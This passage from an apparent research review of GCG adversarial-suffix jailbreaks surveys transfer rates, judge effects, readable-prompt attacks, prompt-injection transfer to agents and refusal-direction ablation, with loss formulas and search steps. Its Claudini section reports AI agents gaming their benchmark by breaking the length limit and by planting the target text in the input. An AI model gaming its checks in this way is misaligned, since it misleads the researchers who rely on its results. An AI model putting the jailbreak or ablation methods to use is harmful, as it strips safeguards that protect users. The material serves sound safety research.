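| Three suffixes joined together | 79.6% | 24.2% | 38.4% | 1.3% | 14.4% |
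| Any of the four | 86.6% | 46.9% | 47.9% | 2.1% | 66.0% |

In the bottom row, which has the highest figures, an attack counts as a success if any of the four suffixes worked. The rule for Google's PaLM 2 was more generous still. The researchers set the GPT and Claude models to give the same reply every time, but they allowed PaLM 2's replies to vary and counted a success if any of eight replies per suffix complied. Its 66.0% therefore allows up to 32 tries per request. The paper also gives other figures for the GPT models, with rates of up to 84% for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in the introduction, and 87.9% and 53.6% in a later passage.

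No single suffix worked well on every model. Joining three together raised the attack success rate on GPT-3.5 from 47.4% to 79.6% but lowered it on GPT-4, which often failed to interpret the longer string and responded with a request for clarification. Adding Guanaco to the search made a large difference on Claude 1 and almost none on Claude 2. All four suffixes together bypassed Claude 2's refusals on eight of the 388 requests.

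Zou and colleagues suggest that their attacks may have worked so well on GPT-3.5 because Vicuna's developers trained it on ChatGPT's replies, which makes it roughly a copy of GPT-3.5. Attacks on image classifiers transfer unusually well between a model and its copy. The researchers propose training similar copies of Claude and GPT-4 to see whether the success rates on those models would rise. If this explanation is right, the 86.6% success rate on GPT-3.5 is weak evidence about transfer between unrelated models.

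The attack also took more manual work than the table shows. One of the researchers spent up to 30 seconds rewording each request that still failed on GPT-3.5, and nearly all of them then worked. The researchers had to draw Claude 2 into a word game before it gave the harmful reply that the paper reproduces. They suspected that a filter in Claude's chat interface was blocking some requests before they reached the model, so the 2.1% may partly reflect the filter.

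These figures are for particular versions of each chatbot, including the March 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Zou and colleagues shared their results with the companies before publication and expected their published examples to stop working.

### How much depends on the judge

Many later studies, like much of the early work on GCG, count an attack as successful if the reply contains no phrase from a list of refusal phrases. This can be very misleading on Llama 2. Cakar and colleagues ran standard GCG on Llama 2 7B for 200 steps and tested the resulting universal suffix on new requests. The suffix succeeded 76% of the time by the refusal-phrase rule, but two safety classifiers, Meta's Llama Guard and the one from HarmBench, labeled none of the replies harmful. Even with no suffix, 39% of the replies lacked a refusal phrase.

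So the suffix changed the wording of many replies without making them harmful. A run of the original 500 steps might have done better, but the result is consistent with the 4% success rate that a fine-tuned classifier gave GCG on Llama 2 in Nguyen and colleagues' comparison of judges. Later papers can therefore report success rates similar to those from 2023 for attacks that achieve much less. Some of the 2023 successes on Llama 2 may still have been real, because Zou and colleagues defined success as an actual attempt at the task.

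The gap is smaller on some newer models. In *The Resurgence of GCG Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models*, Tan, Li and colleagues (2025) re-evaluated GCG on three open models, averaging each result over ten runs. On Qwen2.5 0.5B, a very small model, GCG succeeded on 93.3% of AdvBench requests by the refusal-phrase rule and 62.6% when GPT-4o judged the replies. On Llama 3.2 1B, the rates were 68.7% and 39.9%. The drops are large, but the attack clearly still works on both models.

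GCG's success rate also depends on the kind of request. Tan and colleagues had GPT-4o write a set of harmful coding requests, and GCG's success rate on Llama 3.2 rose from 39.9% to 63.4% with the same judge. They suggest that harmful intent is harder for a model to recognise in code. Many programming tasks also have both harmful and legitimate uses, which could make a model more likely to help with them. AdvBench contains relatively few such ambiguous requests, so a model's score on it may not predict how the model handles other requests.

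### Where the attacker puts the tokens

GCG normally places its tokens after the request, but the algorithm doesn't require this. *Beyond Suffixes* (Eddoubi, Abdullahi and Hassan, 2026) ran the search with the tokens in each position on five open models of about 7 billion parameters, using 100 AdvBench requests and GPT-4 to judge the replies. Neither position was better on every model. Prefixes had a higher success rate than suffixes on Qwen2.5 7B (60% to 45%), but a lower one on Mistral 7B (71% to 94%).

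They then tried moving the finished suffixes to the start of the prompt. On the model used in the search, counting a success in either position raised the success rate by no more than six percentage points. The gain was much larger for some transfer attacks. Suffixes from Llama 2 worked on Vicuna for 24% of requests in their original position, but for 73% when a success in either position counted. Having two tries can't explain this increase, since two independent tries, each with a 24% chance of success, would give only 42%.

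*SlotGCG* (2026) searches for the best places in a prompt to insert adversarial tokens, then reuses those places for new requests. It repeats the 388-behaviour transfer test on newer targets such as GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, with tokens optimised on Vicuna. It reports that choosing the positions preserves or improves GCG's transfer. Both studies suggest that a test which adds tokens only at the end can make a model look more robust than it is.

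### Are larger models harder to attack?

Several studies report lower success rates on larger models. Cakar and colleagues tested Soft-GCG, their continuous version of the attack, on four sizes of Google's Gemma 3. The success rate fell from 100% at 270 million parameters to 57.7% at 1 billion, 33.6% at 4 billion and 0% at 12 billion. However, they counted any reply without a refusal phrase as a success, and the smallest model became incoherent under attack, so its 100% includes nonsensical replies.

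Tan and colleagues measured a success rate of 4.0% on GPT-OSS-20B, an open reasoning model from OpenAI. They say the rate declines because larger models have more complicated losses that are harder to search. But their three models come from different developers and differ in many ways besides size. They also tested only 20,000 candidates per run, about 8% of the number in the 2023 experiments.

The same problem affects a comparison by Turbal, Metevier and colleagues (2026), in *Greedy Coordinate Diffusion*. GCG succeeded on 4.2% of requests to Llama 3 70B, no better than making the requests without any attack. The researchers gave each attack at most an hour, which allows fewer candidates to be tested on a larger model because each one takes longer to evaluate. They also stored the models' weights at low precision to save memory. Low precision alone can defeat GCG, which scored 0% on Llama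 3 8B at low precision and 25% at the usual precision.

Safety training can matter more than size. In 2023, GCG did far better on Vicuna 7B than on Llama 2 7B, though the two models have the same number of parameters. The evidence supports only the claim that GCG with a modest amount of compute often fails on larger models with good safety training. Stronger searches have succeeded where GCG failed, so its failure doesn't show that those models have no adversarial suffixes.

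### Making the prompt readable

GCG's suffixes tend to read as gibberish because the loss measures only their effect on the reply, so filters that look for improbable text can catch them easily. Zou and colleagues did notice traces of meaning, including a fragment that seemed to ask the model to restate the first sentence and begin with "Sure".

Greedy Coordinate Diffusion, the method that Turbal and colleagues introduce, produces fluent prompts by changing where the candidate tokens come from. Instead of shortlisting them by gradient, it gets them from a diffusion language model, which learns to fill in hidden tokens anywhere in a text using the words on both sides. The search works as follows:

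1. It starts with 80 hidden tokens, which will become the whole prompt.
2. It picks a quarter of the positions at random and takes the diffusion model's 32 likeliest tokens for each.
3. It samples some of these tokens and puts each into its own copy of the prompt.
4. The diffusion model fills in any tokens that are still hidden, since the target model can't read an incomplete prompt.
5. The search scores each completed draft, keeps the new token from the best one, and returns to the second step.

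The score adds two penalties to GCG's loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{target}} + \beta\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{PPL}} + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{guard}}$$

Here $\mathcal{L}_{\text{target}}$ is GCG's loss, $\mathcal{L}_{\text{PPL}}$ is high when the prompt is improbable text, and $\mathcal{L}_{\text{guard}}$ is high when a safety filter would probably flag it. The weights $\beta$ and $\lambda$ scale the two penalties. An attacker can compute the first two terms from the target model's output probabilities, so the search needs no gradients.

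On 48 requests from the JailbreakBench benchmark, this method succeeded on 85.4% with Llama 3 8B and 70.8% with Llama 3 70B, according to the HarmBench classifier. GCG's rates were 0% and 4.2%, but the two methods weren't tested on equal terms. Besides the effect of low precision on GCG, the new method had an extra stage. It kept searching after its first success, had a language model score the full replies, and picked the best prompt from a pool of at least eight.

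The method raised Llama 3 70B's compliance from 4.2% of the requests with no attack to 70.8%, which shows that a search over individual tokens can break a large model without gradients. Its advantage over other readable attacks is smaller on weaker models. Mistral 7B answered 52.1% of the requests with no attack, 100% under the new method, and 95.8% under AutoDAN, which evolves readable prompts by repeated mutation.

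### Transfer since 2023

*Investigating Adversarial Trigger Transfer in Large Language Models* (2024) challenged the transfer results most directly. It reproduced the transfer to GPT-3.5 but found little transfer to GPT-4 and none to Llama 2 or Google's Gemma. Suffixes didn't even transfer between the 7B and 13B versions of Llama 2.

The study links these failures to how developers trained the models. Suffixes from other models failed on Llama 2 and Gemma, which had learned from people's preferences between replies. Such suffixes worked on several models without this training, including Guanaco, though there were exceptions. GPT-3.5 was vulnerable despite preference training, possibly because it is similar to Vicuna.

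*Investigating Adversarial Trigger Transfer in Large Language Models* also weakens the claim about universal suffixes. Two of the three suffixes optimised on the Llama 2 models in that study produced no harmful replies from those same models. This is compatible with the 84% from 2023, which came from a single successful suffix. The study claims only that GCG can't reliably find transferable suffixes, not that none exist.

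On less resistant models, a suffix optimised for one request often works on others. *AnchorRep* (2026) tested 15 such suffixes on other requests. Those that ended their search with a loss of 1.5 or more, and so looked like failures, worked on 71.3% of other requests, compared with 46.3% for those with a lower loss. Zou and colleagues had seen a similar pattern when transferring suffixes between models. The success rate on black-box models rose during the first half of a run and then declined, even as the loss kept falling. Driving the loss as low as possible can overfit a suffix to the request and the model used in the search.

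In 2026, Eddoubi and colleagues optimised suffixes on each of five open models and tried them on the other four. Even when they counted a success in either position, suffixes from other models never worked on Llama 2 and worked on at most 5% of requests to Qwen2.5, but they worked on between 52% and 73% of requests to Vicuna. So Vicuna, the main source of the suffixes in 2023, is also an unusually easy target.

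Recent papers often still test GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o as their commercial models. *SALSA* (2026) trains a generator on adversarial suffixes from Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1, then uses it to produce new ones. With 100 tries per request, it succeeded on 99% of requests to GPT-3.5 and 45% to GPT-4o. AmpleGCG-Plus, an earlier generator, reached 22% on GPT-4o with the same number of tries, using the better of its two versions. If the tries were independent, a success rate of about 0.6% per try would be enough to produce the 45%. Real requests vary in difficulty, but the 45% can't be compared with the one-try results from 2023.

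*Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) covers the newest commercial targets. Prompt injection hides instructions in material that an AI agent reads, such as an email, to make the agent do something its user didn't request. The researchers optimised GCG suffixes on Qwen3 4B, a small open model, then tried the successful ones on seven other models.

About 25% to 36% of the attacks still worked on other standard Qwen3 models. Even on the 235B version, 24.4% of suffixes made for a single task and 29.6% of universal ones worked, and its reasoning version was only slightly more resistant. The attack mostly failed outside the Qwen family, with success rates below 2% on GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5. On Gemini 2.5 Flash, 1.9% of single-task suffixes and 7.7% of universal ones worked.

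All of these commercial models date from 2025. There is no known public test of gradient-found suffixes on the leading commercial models released in 2026, so we can't tell from published evidence whether they are vulnerable. The 2025 results suggest that suffixes found on a small open model are unlikely to transfer easily, but the researchers used only one source model, and suffixes found by searching over several might transfer better.

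### Gradients compared with search, reinforcement learning and people

An attacker who can send prompts to a model doesn't need to rely on transfer. The attacker can instead adjust each prompt in response to the model's replies. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, tried three approaches of this kind along with GCG while testing 12 defences:

- **Search:** a language model rewrites promising prompts, another model scores the results, and the best ones go into the next round.
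- **Reinforcement learning:** an attacking model proposes prompts, observes the replies, and has its own weights updated to make high-scoring prompts more likely.
- **People:** more than 500 participants competed online for $20,000 in prizes.

Nasr and colleagues ran GCG against only one of the 12 defences, a protective prompt called RPO. GCG succeeded 96% of the time and reinforcement learning 98%, but the difference is too small, and the test too narrow, to establish that either method is better. They nevertheless call current gradient attacks unreliable and generally recommend the other three approaches. They point out that GCG is slow, compute-intensive and hard to tune, and that small changes in wording can affect a language model unpredictably.

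Its authors, who include Nicholas Carlini and Milad Nasr from the GCG paper, point out that skilled people have regularly found jailbreaks of language models where automated attacks failed. Researchers had expected the opposite, because simple gradient attacks on image classifiers found weaknesses far more effectively than people could.

The data comparing people with automated search are better, although they leave out GCG. People and an automated search both attempted 29 prompt-injection scenarios, each combining a model with a defence. At least one person succeeded in every scenario, while the search succeeded in 69%, using up to 800 queries per scenario. But hundreds of people may have tried the same scenario, whereas the search had only one run. Only three people attempted all 29. The best of them succeeded in 75%, and the other two did worse than the search. So people did better as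 a group, but the typical participant may not have done better than the search.

Search also looks much stronger than transferred suffixes on recent commercial models. Without any added defence, it reached a 75% success rate on GPT-5 mini, and its successful attacks took a median of 58 queries. The transferred GCG suffixes in *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* stayed below 2% on the same model. The two studies used different tasks, so the exact gap means little, but its size suggests that feedback from the target helps an attacker more than gradients from an unrelated model.

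### Attack algorithms designed by AI agents

Most of the weak results for GCG come from default settings or small budgets, so they don't show how much better a gradient attack could be. *Claudini* (2026) investigated this by having AI agents design algorithms for finding jailbreak prompts, rather than write the prompts themselves. The agents had more than 30 existing attack algorithms, mainly GCG and methods derived from it, together with their past results. They repeatedly wrote a new algorithm, ran it with a fixed amount of compute, and used the outcome to plan the next one. Most of the experiments used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 as the agent.

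The benchmark used random targets to measure the quality of the search alone. An algorithm had to find 15 input tokens that made a model output 10 tokens drawn at random from its vocabulary, so it couldn't exploit phrases the model was already likely to output. Claude ran 100 experiments on Qwen2.5 7B, Llama 2 7B and Gemma 7B. On new targets for Qwen2.5, Claude's best algorithm reached an average loss of 0.26. The strongest existing method reached 4.02 with its original settings and 2.45 after a standard program tuned them.

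Claude achieved this mostly by combining known techniques and adjusting their settings. The best algorithm builds on Hu and colleagues' continuous method and adds a technique from another attack for rescaling gradients inside the model. A well-tuned continuous method can now beat GCG and its descendants, although the poor performance of PEZ and GBDA in the 2023 experiments had made searching over whole tokens seem necessary.

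The agents depended on that earlier research. Claude's best training loss was 2.12 when it started with only GCG and internet access, compared with 0.12 when it had the full library. Some agents also tried to game the benchmark. In one experiment, after Claude ran out of real improvements, it exceeded the length limit and searched for random seeds that happened to give better results. This lowered the training loss but didn't help on new targets. An agent using OpenAI's GPT-5.5 found that it could put the target text in the starting input, and the researchers excluded that version from their main comparison.

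The algorithms from the random-target benchmark also worked on a more realistic task, prompt injection against Meta-SecAlign-70B, a version of Llama 3.3 trained to resist it. In each of 50 tests, the attacker added 20 optimised tokens to an injected instruction to try to make the model reply "Hacked" instead of answering the user. The best agent-designed algorithms succeeded every time, compared with 82% for the best existing method after tuning. The agents had not used this model or task during development.

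Only the algorithm carried over from one model to another. It had to search for new suffixes using Meta-SecAlign's own gradients, so the 100% is a white-box result and isn't comparable with the transfer rates for commercial chatbots. It also doesn't show that gradients are necessary for attacking this model. Nasr and colleagues' search method succeeded 96% of the time against Meta-SecAlign-70B in a different test, where the injected instructions had to make an agent carry out harmful actions.

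In another experiment, the agents attacked GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B, an OpenAI model that labels messages as safe or unsafe. The best existing method made it pass 47.5% of 40 harmful queries about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, and the best agent-designed method raised this to 80%. Tan and colleagues reached only 4.0% on the closely related GPT-OSS-20B. Making a classifier give the wrong label is probably easier than getting a detailed harmful answer, but the gap is still a reason not to treat a low score from a small GCG run as a measure of a model's security.

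*Claudini* says its results are not a step change in jailbreak strength, and it predicts limited misuse because the algorithms need gradients from the target model.

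## What happens inside the model when a suffix works?

When a GCG suffix works, the model's activations no longer show the pattern that normally comes before a refusal. In the small open models studied most closely, the suffix does this largely by dominating the attention of the last few tokens before the reply. Researchers still disagree about what the missing pattern represents and whether a single direction in activation space captures it.

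To find what causes refusal inside a model, researchers first look for a pattern in the activations that distinguishes requests the model refuses from requests it answers. The pattern might accompany refusal without causing it, so they then change the pattern directly and check whether the model's behaviour changes.

### Finding and removing the refusal direction

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, did this for 13 open chat models with between 1.8 billion and 72 billion parameters. They ran each model on 128 harmful instructions and 128 harmless ones, and recorded the activations at the template tokens that follow the user's request. Subtracting the harmless average from the harmful one gave them a candidate vector for every combination of layer and position. They tried all the candidates on further instructions and kept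 the one that best prevented refusals when they erased it and best caused them when they added it, with little effect on anything else. Dividing that vector by its length gives a unit vector $r$, the refusal direction. Erasing it from an activation $x$, which researchers call ablation, means subtracting the part of $x$ that lies along $r$:

$$x' = x - (x\cdot r)\,r$$

Suppose activations had only two dimensions, with a harmful average of $(4, 5)$ and a harmless average of $(1, 1)$. The difference is $(3, 4)$, which has length 5, so $r$ is $(0.6, 0.8)$. A new harmful request has the activation $(5, 5)$. Its component along $r$ is $5\times0.6 + 5\times0.8 = 7$, and subtracting $7r = (4.2, 5.6)$ leaves $(0.8, -0.6)$. A harmless request at $(2, 1)$ has a component of 2, and ablation changes it to $(0.8, -0.6)$ too. The later layers receive the same vector for both requests, so they can't treat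 them differently. In a real model, the two activations would differ in thousands of other dimensions, so the model can still understand what the user wants.

Adding the vector has the opposite effect. In the example, adding $(3, 4)$ to the harmless request moves it to $(5, 5)$, where the harmful request was.

Arditi and colleagues erased the direction at every layer and token position, and models that had refused nearly all of 100 harmful instructions mostly stopped refusing. Adding it at a single layer made the models refuse harmless instructions. Gemma 7B, for instance, declined to list the physical benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous.

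They also built the ablation into the weights, which has the same effect as erasing the direction while the model runs. Doing this to a 70-billion-parameter model cost less than $5 in compute. They compared the edited models with GCG using 159 requests from HarmBench and its classifier. Two of the columns below differ only in whether the model received its default system prompt, the standing instructions a developer places before the user's request. All the GCG figures were measured with the system prompt.

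| Model | Direction erased | Direction erased, no system prompt | One GCG suffix for many requests | Separate GCG suffix for each request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 22.6% | 79.9% | 20.0% | 34.5% |
| Llama 2 13B | 6.9% | 61.0% | 8.7% | 28.0% |
| Llama 2 70B | 4.4% | 62.9% | 5.5% | 36.0% |
| Qwen 7B | 79.2% | 74.8% | 73.3% | 79.5% |
| Qwen 14B | 84.3% | 74.8% | 75.5% | 83.5% |

On Qwen, erasing one direction worked about as well as running a separate GCG search for every request, but on Llama 2 with its system prompt, it worked much less well. An attacker who can edit the weights can also leave out the system prompt, but there are no GCG figures for Llama 2 without it, so the comparison doesn't settle which attack is stronger on that model. The low success rates for erasure with the system prompt suggest that Llama 2 can still refuse through some mechanism that the erased direction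 doesn't capture.

The edit left most other abilities intact. For the largest model in each family, scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, changed by at most 1.4 percentage points. Scores on TruthfulQA fell consistently, perhaps because its questions cover subjects such as stereotypes and conspiracy theories, where models are already close to refusing.

### What a suffix does to the direction

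Arditi and colleagues tested one adversarial suffix that worked on Qwen 1.8B. They ran the model on 128 harmful instructions in three versions: alone, with that suffix, and with a random suffix of the same length. At the last token before the reply, the activations pointed strongly along the refusal direction for the plain instructions and for those with a random suffix. With the adversarial suffix, they looked much like the activations for harmless instructions.

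The researchers traced this change to attention, the part of each layer that carries information from one token position to another. Each layer has several attention heads, and each head adds a weighted mixture of information from earlier tokens to the current activation. The eight heads that contributed most to the refusal direction normally gave most weight to the harmful instruction. With the adversarial suffix, they gave more weight to the suffix instead, and their contribution to the refusal direction fell sharply.

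That analysis covered one suffix on one small model. Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, tested the same idea on a far larger scale. They used GCG to make 10,000 suffixes for each of four open models, 100 for each of 100 requests, and tried every suffix on the other 99 requests. For each pair, they measured the "suffix push", which is how far the suffix moved the activation away from the refusal direction $v$:

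$$\Delta = a_{\text{request}}\cdot v - a_{\text{request + suffix}}\cdot v$$

On all four models, suffixes with a larger push succeeded more often. An increase of one standard deviation in the push multiplied the odds of success by about 3.6 on Llama 3.2 1B and about 35 on Llama 2 7B. Even a statistical model that also included the request's starting position and the suffix's movement in other directions accounted for 69% of the variation on Qwen2.5 3B and only 19% on Llama 3.2 1B.

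These are correlations, so Ball and colleagues also added a reward for the push to GCG's loss. On Llama 3.2, the best of six reward strengths raised the success rate from 1.4% to 2.1%, and the two highest strengths lowered it. The push seems to help cause success on this model, though the gain was small.

### How the suffix dominates attention

In *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers*, Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif (2025) asked why some GCG suffixes work on many more requests than others. They optimised 1,200 suffixes on Gemma 2 2B, each for a single request, and combined them with 741 harmful instructions to make almost 900,000 prompts. Most suffixes worked on more than 2% of the instructions, and the strongest worked on between 20% and 60%.

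In their first experiment, Ben-Tov and colleagues looked for the path by which a suffix affects the reply. The last few tokens of the prompt belong to the chat template, and the model computes the first token of its reply from the last of them. The researchers took 1,000 successful jailbreaks and blocked these template tokens from attending to the suffix, but left the suffix in the prompt. Nearly all the jailbreaks then failed. Blocking the reply tokens from attending directly to the suffix only occasionally made a jailbreak fail.

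The suffix does more than produce the affirmative opening, such as "Sure", that GCG optimizes for. To test this, the researchers wrote the opening into the reply themselves and again blocked the path through the template tokens. If that path supplied only the opening, the jailbreaks should still have worked, but for most suffixes more than 60% of them failed.

They also tested whether this path could produce a jailbreak by itself. They paired 300 failed attacks with successful ones that used the same instruction, then copied the attention layers' outputs at the template tokens from each successful run into the failed one. The failed prompts kept their own suffixes, but the model now complied in most cases. The copied values came from only a few token positions, so most of what makes the suffix work is present at those positions before the model generates any output.

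To measure how much each part of the prompt contributes at this point, Ben-Tov and colleagues defined a dominance score. Let $Y$ be the total that attention adds to the last template token's activation at some layer, and $Y_S$ the portion that comes from a group of tokens $S$:

$$D_S = \frac{Y_S\cdot Y}{\lVert Y\rVert^2}$$

If the suffix contributes $(3, 1)$ and the instruction $(1, -1)$, the total is $(4, 0)$. The suffix's score is then $12/16$, or 0.75, and the instruction's is 0.25. The scores for all the tokens add up to 1.

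In the upper half of the layers, GCG suffixes had more than 1.5 times the dominance of other kinds of added text, such as formatting instructions, random words and handwritten jailbreaks. The harmful instruction contributed very little when a GCG attack succeeded. Ben-Tov and colleagues call this pattern "hijacking".

Suffixes that worked on more instructions tended to have higher dominance. Across 350 suffixes, the rank correlation between dominance at layer 20 and the share of instructions on which a suffix worked was a moderate 0.55 (95% confidence interval 0.47 to 0.62). The correlation was strongest in a few middle-to-late layers. It persisted when the researchers looked only at prompts that the model had refused, so it doesn't arise merely because successful jailbreaks look different inside the model. They found a similar pattern on Qwen2.5 1.5B.

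As expected, increasing attention to the suffix made the attack more successful. When Ben-Tov and colleagues added a term to GCG's loss that rewarded attention to the suffix, the average suffix worked on 20.9% of instructions to Gemma 2, up from 11.2%, and on 9.5% of instructions to Llama 3.1 8B, up from 2.1%. The gain on Qwen2.5 was smaller, from 35.1% to 38.6%.

They also weakened existing attacks by taking the strongest 1% of the contributions that flowed from the user's text to the template tokens and cutting each to a tenth of its size. GCG's success rate fell from 60% to 9.3% on Gemma 2, 16.3% on Qwen2.5 and 23.7% on Llama 3.1. Scores on two tests of general ability fell by no more than about two percentage points. The suffixes came from searches on the unprotected models, so these results don't show how well the change would work if an attacker optimised against it.

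The attention account fits well with the refusal direction. If the heads that usually write the refusal signal attend to the suffix, they pass on less information about the harmful request, and the signal weakens. However, the dominance score measures only how much the suffix contributes. Ben-Tov and colleagues leave open which directions the suffix strengthens and what role the layers' other components play.

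### One direction or several?

Arditi and colleagues called their result an existence proof because they had shown that a direction with these effects exists, not that it is the only one. In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) used gradient descent instead of averages to look for other directions. Their loss favours a vector that causes refusals when added and prevents them when erased, without the erasure changing the model's replies to harmless requests.

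Every model tested, from the Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families, had sets of up to five perpendicular vectors that could be mixed in any positive proportions to give another refusal direction. These mixtures form a region called a cone. The weakest directions in the cone became less effective as its number of dimensions increased.

Perpendicular vectors can still belong to the same mechanism. Erasing one of them weakened another in later layers, because each layer can mix the two. Wollschläger and colleagues therefore looked for directions that meet a stricter condition: erasing one leaves the other equally present in the activations at every layer. They found several, and on Gemma 2 2B, erasing four or more of these together worked better than erasing the direction computed from averaged activations. When they added a term for one of these directions to GCG's loss, GCG found suffixes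 that suppressed it and jailbroke the model 36% of the time.

The extra directions may matter much less than the main one. In experiments on Qwen3 8B, *Fast Multi-dimensional Refusal Subspaces via RFM-AGOP* (2026) found that ablation became much less effective when it left out the strongest direction. Adding the second direction caused a few refusals before the output turned to nonsense, and adding the third or fourth did almost nothing.

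*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) compared eleven kinds of refusal, including refusals of hate speech, incomplete questions and tasks the model can't perform. The extracted directions were mostly 53 to 66 degrees apart (cosine similarities of 0.4 to 0.6). Adding any of them made the models refuse more, and refusals of harmful and harmless requests rose together in much the same way whichever direction was added. The directions differed mainly in the wording they produced. One made the model stress that it wasn't human, and another made it say it didn't understand. At the highest strengths the models refused almost everything, which would make any refusal directions look alike, but the pattern was similar at lower strengths.

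Ablation separated the directions more clearly. On Gemma 2 9B, erasing the direction for any single kind of refusal removed at most 14% of refusals in a mixed test set. Erasing a single direction computed from all eleven kinds together removed 81%, and the same method removed 70% on Llama 3 8B and 87% on Qwen 7B. A model can therefore represent different refusals differently and still be vulnerable to the removal of one direction, if the attacker computes it from a broad enough sample. *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (2026) likewise argues that finding several directions doesn't show that an attacker needs to remove several ("abliteration" is a common name for removing refusal by ablation).

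A suffix's effect inside a model may also depend on how developers train the model. *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* (2026) compared a model's refusal activations with the activation changes that refusal training would produce. The two had similar average directions and were spread over a similar number of dimensions. If most refusals in the training data start with the same few words, training will keep pushing the activations in nearly the same direction. The study reports that more varied openings can spread refusal over more dimensions and weaken ablation attacks. If so, the single direction in the 2024 models may partly reflect repetitive training data.

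Other researchers treat refusal as a pattern that a few directions can't fully describe. Nanfack and colleagues developed an optimal-transport attack that changes the spread of the activations as well as their average. On Qwen2.5 32B, it succeeded 75.9% of the time, compared with 57.6% for erasing one direction at every layer. The difference was only about four percentage points on the 7B and 14B versions. Their attack worked best when they edited one or two layers about halfway through the model, which they take as a sign that refusal may be localised. But editing a layer also affects the layers after it, so the best layer to edit isn't necessarily where the model computes its refusal.

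There is also evidence of redundancy in the weights. *Faithfulness to Refusal* (2026) used two methods to choose small sets of components to modify so that a model would refuse. Both sets worked, though they overlapped by only 3% to 6%, so it is unlikely that any one set is the only source of refusal.

### Does the model still register that a request is harmful?

The refusal direction comes from comparing harmful requests with harmless ones, so it could represent the harmfulness of the request, the decision to refuse, or both. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, tried to distinguish these using requests that models handle wrongly. At the last token of the user's request, harmful requests that the model answered had activations close to those of other harmful requests. At the last token of the whole prompt, which includes the template tokens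 after the request, their activations were closer to those of other requests that the model answered. So activations at the end of the request seem to carry information about harm, and those at the end of the prompt about whether the model will refuse.

Zhao and colleagues then added each direction to harmless requests and asked the model whether the request could cause harm, telling it to answer "Certainly" or "No". Adding the harmfulness direction changed the answer to "Certainly", while the refusal direction usually left it at "No". They conclude that the refusal direction doesn't reverse the model's judgment of harm.

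This test shows that the two directions have different effects, but it is weaker evidence about the model's judgment. In the comments on *llms encode harmfulness and refusal separately*, a LessWrong post about the work, a reader pointed out that answering "No" isn't the same as declining to answer. The researchers replied that the refusal direction mainly seems to produce words associated with refusal, and that these words depend on the context. But if the direction makes "No" more likely, the model could answer "No" even if its judgment had changed.

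Arditi and colleagues found that their suffix strongly suppressed the refusal direction. They note that a 2023 study of how models represent concepts found that suffixes barely changed the representation of harmfulness. Despite the apparent conflict, both findings could be correct if a suffix mainly affects the decision to refuse.

*HARC* (Chua, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that the relationship between the model's refusal and harmfulness directions changes with depth. In Llama 3.1 8B, they are closely aligned around layer 12 and nearly perpendicular in the late layers. Among successful jailbreaks, DAN, a handwritten prompt that gives the model a persona, suppressed the refusal signal but not the harmfulness signal, while CodeAttack, which disguises a request as code, suppressed both.

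PAIR, which rewrites the request, suppressed the harmfulness signal but left the refusal direction active, and the model complied anyway. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that the refusal direction alone determines whether a model refuses. Under both DAN and PAIR, the harmfulness and refusal signals were strong again once the model began to write its harmful reply, but this was too late to change the outcome. Chua and colleagues did not include GCG in this comparison. *Robust Harmful Features Under Jailbreak Attacks* (2026) provides related evidence that attacks suppress some attention heads, while others still carry information about harmful content even when the attack succeeds.

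Many attacks that don't use activations still change them in similar ways. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2025) found that jailbreak prompts markedly reduced the similarity between a model's activations and the refusal direction. *Understanding Jailbreak Success* (2024) found that successful jailbreaks had lower harmfulness signals in most of the models it tested, although the jailbreak types that lowered the signal most, such as poems and distracting text, weren't the most successful.

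An attack can affect the refusal direction without targeting internal representations. GCG's original loss measures only the probability of the target words, and a person can write a DAN prompt without measuring anything, yet both kinds of attack can affect that direction. GCG also doesn't require a correct theory of how refusal works, because its search can exploit any internal change that makes the target words more likely.

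## What changes when a text attack aims at activations instead of words?

An activation-guided text attack keeps GCG's search over tokens but measures its loss on the model's activations, usually along the refusal direction. When Cakar and colleagues tried this on Llama 2, the suffixes removed refusal phrases but almost never produced harmful replies. Other attacks that use activations have done much better. But better output objectives have also produced large gains, so some of the advantage may come from comparison with GCG's original loss, which is weak.

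### A loss without a target sentence

The simplest version of Cakar and colleagues' loss, the single-site loss, squares an activation's component along the refusal direction at one chosen layer and position. The all-site loss averages these squares over all $L$ layers and the whole set of positions $P$. If $z_p^{(\ell)}(x)$ is the component at layer $\ell$ and position $p$ for a prompt $x$, the all-site loss is

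$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{all}}(x) = \frac{1}{L\,|P|}\sum_{\ell=1}^{L}\sum_{p\in P}\left(z_p^{(\ell)}(x)\right)^2$$

Suppose a model had two layers and two positions, with refusal signal values of 3 and 1 in the first layer and 2 and 0 in the second. If the attacker targets the 3, the single-site loss is its square, 9, while the all-site loss is the mean of the four squares, 3.5. A suffix that changes the four values to 0, 4, 3 and 1 lowers the single-site loss to 0 but raises the all-site loss to 6.5. The refusal signal has only moved to other sites, so the model may well still refuse.

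The all-site loss can't suppress the signal everywhere either. In these models, each token's activations depend only on that token and the ones before it, so a suffix can't change the activations of the request that precedes it. Those activations add the same amount to the loss whichever suffix the search tries.

Cakar and colleagues give two reasons to prefer a loss of this kind. First, they argue that it targets the mechanism of refusal. Second, a suffix that suppresses the refusal direction might work better on new requests, because that direction comes from averages over many requests. GCG needs a target sentence for each request, and the search can fit that sentence's wording too closely.

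### Fewer refusal phrases, hardly any harmful replies

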